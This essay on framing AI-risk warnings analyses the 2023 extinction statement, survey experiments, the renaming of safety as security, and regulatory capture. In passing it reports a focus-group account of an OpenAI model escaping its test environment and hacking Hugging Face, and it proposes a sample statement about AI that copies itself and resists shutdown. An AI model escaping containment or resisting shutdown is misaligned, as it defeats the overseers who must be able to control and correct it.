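Many warnings describe a danger and leave the remedy to others. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this is risky. It reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some of them read an invented politician's statement about AI and automation, which was randomly assigned to be optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic version, about lost jobs and worse working conditions, raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage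 points. But it didn't direct them towards a particular policy. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly, and by about as much among people who had read the optimistic version. A tax on robots was an exception, with more support among people who had read the pessimistic version than among those who had read the optimistic one.

People who want action but have no firm view of what it should be are a convenient audience for someone who wants to use a warning to promote a bill they already have. The experiment used statements about jobs, so it is only indirect evidence about warnings of catastrophe. It still suggests that researchers should name a measure themselves and estimate how much it would lower the risk, instead of quoting the size of the whole risk. Gould and Bostock did this for the proposed wait between AI models.

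The weakness of this practice is false precision, as when Australia's apple analysts put a number on "negligible". If nobody can estimate a measure's effect, researchers should say so and explain what evidence would settle the question. They may also lack the relevant expertise, since an expert on neural networks can know very little about export law.

If several measures would work, researchers should recommend the one that least burdens people who pose no danger. Someone who uses a warning to justify a sweeping measure can present it as the only option until somebody describes a milder one. WTO law contains the same principle, but it is hard to apply, as New Zealand found when it proposed a milder rule for apples. Researchers can help by publishing a comparison of the options before a dispute starts. Someone who insists on zero risk can still reject every milder measure, and sometimes the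 milder measure is too weak. For example, companies that monitor only the models they host will miss anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

### Writing limits into the recommendation

Researchers who recommend a new power can recommend its limits in the same document. One such limit, a purpose limitation, bars officials from using data or powers for any aim except the one that justified them. For example, a law on tracking AI chips could let officials use the location records only to find smuggled chips. Published counts of each use would help outsiders see whether officials were obeying, and an expiry date would force legislators to look at the counts.

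Expiry dates and counts of how often a power is used work much better together. Congress kept renewing Section 215 while the bulk collection of phone records was secret, because most members and the public had no figures that might have alarmed them. But the FBI's searches for Americans under Section 702 fell sharply once overseers were counting them and the law was always close to its next renewal.

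Strict purpose limits are hard to keep. An officer who finds evidence of a murder while looking for smuggled chips will want to use it, and most voters would agree, so legislators tend to add exceptions. Counting how often officials use a power doesn't measure whether they use it well. An expiry date can fall in the middle of an unrelated dispute, as Section 702's did in June 2026. If the danger is growing, the law should require a vote well before the power expires, so that a delay in the legislature doesn't leave people unprotected.

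### Interests, exclusions and public objections

People who recommend a measure should say who would profit from it, including themselves. Legislators who knew that Thorn sold scanning software had a reason to ask for independent tests of the software. But disclosure is a weaker protection than it seems. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which advisers helped other people estimate the value of jars of coins. Advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they disclosed it, and their listeners did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure therefore works best when it prompts somebody to check the advice.

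Researchers can also name measures that their argument does not support. A virologist who wants DNA companies to screen orders could add that the danger is no reason to exclude foreign students. That one sentence gives a journalist or an opposing legislator something to quote when a minister uses the danger to justify excluding them. But no list can cover every misuse, and a minister may claim that the researchers accepted whatever they left out. A long list also starts to look like a political programme, which will put off readers who disagree with parts of it.

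If someone misuses the argument anyway, the people who first made it can object in public. Martin Cetron of the CDC refused to support the border order, but the public learned this only seven months later, from anonymous sources, and he confirmed it under his own name some time after that. Historians can call Title 42 absorption with some confidence largely because of his testimony, but it came too late to help most of the people affected. Bostrom distanced his paper from mass surveillance, but only in a student newspaper that few legislators read.

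A researcher who objects can lose a job, a grant or access to officials. Ten of the 17 experts Wei and colleagues interviewed described academic capture, in which companies influence researchers, for instance by funding their work. A group can share the risk by agreeing in advance who will speak and what kind of misuse will prompt a response. *Keys Under Doormats* answered James Comey quickly, probably in part because several of the cryptographers who wrote it had worked together before.

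### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its one sentence said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a worldwide priority, and compared that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center kept the text short to make the subject easier to raise and to let experts see how many others shared their concern.

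The one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk contains no account of how AI could cause extinction and no specific policy to prevent it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds little on either point. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called for guardrails, new institutions and "global action", but he didn't name a law.

People with opposed aims could cite the statement. Sam Altman, who signed it, had asked the Senate for a licensing agency two weeks earlier. A security official could cite it to support monitoring what users ask AI models, and a rival of Meta, whose leaders did not sign, could cite it to support restrictions on open-weight models. A campaigner for a worldwide halt could cite it too, as could a general who wanted the United States to build superintelligence before China. The comparisons to nuclear war and pandemics don't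 narrow the choice of policy, because governments have responded to nuclear weapons with both inspections and larger arsenals, and to pandemics with both vaccines and closed borders.

The signatories disagreed about measures. When California considered SB 1047 in 2024, Hinton and Bengio supported the bill and Altman's company opposed it. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected to the statement on other grounds, arguing that the greatest risks of a technology have usually come from the people who control it. Anyone who accepts that will want to know whether a measure against extinction would give those people more power, a question the statement does not address.

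A version that followed the practices above might read:

> Within a few years, a developer may train an AI system that copies itself to outside computers and resists attempts to shut it down. Governments should require independent tests for these abilities before anyone uses or releases a model more capable than today's best. We expect the tests to catch only some dangerous systems, and we can't yet estimate what share. Officials should use the results only to prevent loss of control, and should publish yearly counts of tests and blocked releases. Their power under this rule should expire after five years unless the legislature renews it. Some of us work for companies the rule would affect, and some might sell the tests. This danger does not justify searching private messages, weakening copyright or racing another country to build such systems.

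A general who wanted a race could hardly cite this text, and a minister who wanted to read private messages would have to explain away the last sentence. But far fewer people would sign it. Researchers who expect the danger in thirty years would object to the first sentence, and those who expect it to last would object to the expiry date. OpenAI, which wanted more freedom to train on copyrighted work, would dislike the end. If nine in ten of the original signatories accepted each of the six sentences, and their objections were unrelated, the share who accepted all six would be

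0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53,

or just over half. In practice the same people would often object to several sentences, which would make the loss smaller. The first to leave, though, might be the company leaders whose names brought much of the attention.

The longer text would also reach fewer people. A newspaper can print one sentence in full, but it would shorten a paragraph of six, probably cutting the limits first. *Big bang, low bar* describes how the question of extinction reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023, before Britain held its AI Safety Summit that November. Nobody can say how much of this was due to the statement. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, gives more credit to safety advocates' repeated meetings with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak.

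The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 named a pathway, the automation of AI research by AI, and asked for tools to pace it. More than a thousand people signed, so a statement can include a request and still attract many supporters. But the request was broad enough to cover both chip tracking and a treaty. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) complains that such an effort would need China's cooperation, while Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips. These positions are less contradictory than the paper suggests, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms limits while restricting trade with each other. A sentence about China's intended role would have answered the complaint, but would probably have lost the statement some signatures.

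Another option is to publish both texts on the same day with separate lists of signatories. The short text's list would show how many people fear the danger, and the long text's list would show how many agree on a remedy. If the second list had far fewer names, legislators would see how little agreement there was on a remedy.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of the 2023 statement feared that talk of extinction would distract from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

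Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions, all about either extinction, present harms or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not tone. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

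Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, a possible sign that the headlines distracted people from those harms. After correction for the many hypotheses tested, that result fell just short of statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

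This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which a person who starts worrying about extinction stops worrying about bias. But the participants could worry about both without giving anything up, while a legislature has limited hours and a research funder can't spend the same money on two subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi also measured ratings soon after people had read a few headlines, while a campaign may last for years.

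Concern is also a poor predictor of action. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43 per cent of respondents said they intended to sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3 per cent did so when they reached the website. A warning can also be misused even if it distracts nobody from other problems. A voter may still worry about biased software while a minister cites the risk of extinction to justify an unrelated bill.

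For *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Compared with a message about the think tank itself, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and a story raised it by 34 per cent. Legislators responded equally to ethical and economic arguments. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) adds that this held regardless of party. An advocate therefore doesn't have to talk about economic competition to get a legislator's attention. But opening an email doesn't show how a legislator will vote, and the experiment didn't test whether stories led to laws that fit the risk better.

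### What race and security language gains

In *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The unanimous committee vote for the Chip Security Act suggests that she is at least partly right. Voters seem less easily swayed by mentions of China. In April 2026, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters preferred stricter rules on AI even if China might take the lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people rated policies with randomly varied features. On average, they favoured safety over innovation and international rules over national ones.

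An older experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), tested arms-race language directly. Some Americans read that their country should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. A second group read that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. A third read the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of everyone. Only the Musk version had a clear effect, reducing support for more investment in military AI. The nationalist message did little, perhaps because all the participants, including those who read no article, had first been told that an arms race was beginning. The appeal to common humanity also did little, which weakens the case that a change of wording will produce cooperation.

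*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player game in which risky moves brought faster progress but a growing chance of harm. Players who fell behind made more risky moves. A researcher who tells officials that their country is falling behind may therefore encourage them to take the risks the researcher fears. This is an inference from a game in which players really were behind, rather than just being told so, but it is a reason to check such claims carefully before making them.

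Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers more recent evidence, from focus groups in July and August. Conservatives were not persuaded when they heard that Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of catastrophe. Before the second round, the researchers replaced those warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and both conservatives and liberals then found catastrophic risk much more plausible. Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation". These findings support naming a specific pathway to harm and a specific measure, but the groups were small and the researchers changed other parts of the script at the same time.

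The same research shows how easily a well-meant campaign can absorb unrelated policies. Participants supported six proposed measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. One would give citizens a greater say over data centres, which may be a good idea but would not have stopped a model from attacking Hugging Face. The recommended script covers present problems, the incident and future catastrophe, then lists all six measures together. An advocate who uses it should say which problem each measure addresses.

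### Renaming safety as security

On 17 February 2025, three days after Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, Leicht criticized advocates who hoped to win over Republicans by calling their cause AI security. He imagined an AI safety campaigner returning to Congress as head of AI security with the same requests. Legislators would ask what had changed, and "security sounds great to Republicans" would not be an answer. Leicht thought a new name could work only if it signaled that advocates had changed their proposals, and he saw little discussion of which ones they would give up.

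The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* explains that English speakers talk of "safety" when something may be faulty, like an aircraft, and of "security" when they fear an attack. A campaigner who describes the risk of developers losing control of their own models as a security problem therefore invites the audience to look for an attacker. "Security" is the accurate word for the risk that foreign spies will steal a model.

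A reply to Leicht, *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, argues that the movement needs new framing because outsiders think it is only about avoiding being killed, which is unattractive politics. That is a fair reason to talk about more than extinction, but it doesn't justify a label that points to the wrong cause. Leicht's objection is mostly about tactics, and it would lose force if the new name did fool legislators. The better objection is that a misleading name would then help pass measures against the wrong thing.

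By August 2026, Leicht regarded greater government control of AI as inevitable and partly justified. He now wants to keep that control from being concentrated in the intelligence agencies. He suggests protecting whistleblowers and creating an accident investigator that can demand evidence but can't make rules, like the American board that studies plane crashes. He also wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, while people have time to read it, even though it may be imperfect. A legislature that waits for a disaster tends to hand power to the executive, as Congress did with the Patriot Act.

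### Proposals against capture

Even a precise warning has to pass through a regulatory process in which companies have more money and staff than researchers do. In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) argues that this process is especially easy to capture when it deals with AI safety, because the subject is technical, the stakes are high, and a few companies hold most of the power. In surveys that Metcalf cites, between 62 and 79 per cent of people support regulating AI. That support gives legislators a reason to act, but it also helps a company disguise its interest in a rule that enriches it. Metcalf therefore thinks the design of the regulatory process matters as much as its aims.

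Metcalf reviews several remedies and finds them insufficient or underdeveloped. Wei and colleagues, for example, recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for researchers, and stricter rules on transparency and ethics. These measures would help officials notice when a company's proposal mainly serves the company. But they need funding, and the experts a government most needs can earn far more at the companies it regulates.

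*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) develops a more ambitious idea, regulatory markets. The government would set the safety results it wants, license private regulators, and require each AI company to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, which could lower the fixed costs that burden small companies. They might also compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. To catch them, the government would need the expertise it lacked in the first place. Hadfield also proposes registers of frontier models and AI agents. A register is harder for a company to exploit than a licence, provided that officials can't refuse to register a competitor.

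### Dropped caveats, doubtful allies and the cost of silence

Caveats can get lost when a warning is repeated, so a limit is safer in the request itself than in a footnote or a press release. Many retellings dropped Bostrom's careful conditions, and the center was accused of ignoring present harms even though it said in its 2023 press release that they mattered too. "Governments should test frontier models for the ability to copy themselves" is about as short as "governments should act on AI", and it is much harder to cite in support of a trade barrier. Even a caveat that newspapers drop remains on record, so the people who wrote it can point to it later without seeming to have changed their minds. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Battiston and colleagues tested how well audiences remember caveats, so this is still uncertain.

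Campaigners also say they need whatever allies they can find, since a bill needs a majority and few legislators care about AI for the same reason. Nearly every law needs such alliances, and Yandle's bootleggers helped the Baptists close the bars on Sundays. Leicht warned in 2025 against what he called poisoned wins, such as joining environmentalists against data centres, because the movement would take the blame for its allies' least popular ideas. An alliance is safer if researchers would support the measure without the ally and both sides state their reasons openly. For example, a researcher and a China hawk can both back location checks on chips, but the alliance becomes a problem if the researcher lets the hawk present an unrelated tariff as protection against extinction. A researcher who refuses may lose the hawk's vote on the chips, and sometimes that loss will outweigh the benefit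 of refusing.

Silence has costs too. If engineers keep quiet about the dam for fear of the minister's land bill, nobody builds the drains. Suppose that a plain warning has a 30 per cent chance of getting the drains built and a 40 per cent chance of producing the ban on land sales. In the earlier example, the drains bring a net gain of £10 million, while the ban wastes £5 million. The warning is then worth

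0.3 × £10 million − 0.4 × £5 million = £1 million.

A careful warning that reaches fewer people might have a 25 per cent chance of leading to the drains and a 20 per cent chance of leading to the ban, which would make it worth £1.5 million. If the careful wording drew so little attention that the chance of drains fell to 15 per cent, the warning would be worth £0.5 million, less than the plain warning but more than silence.

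When the possible loss is human extinction, this calculation favours reaching more people, because the drawbacks of an unrelated measure look small beside even a slight cut in the risk. That no longer holds if the measure increases the danger. The ban on land sales would not affect the dam, but a race to build superintelligence could cause the accident that the researchers had warned of. A researcher with room for only one caveat should use it to rule out measures that would make the danger worse.
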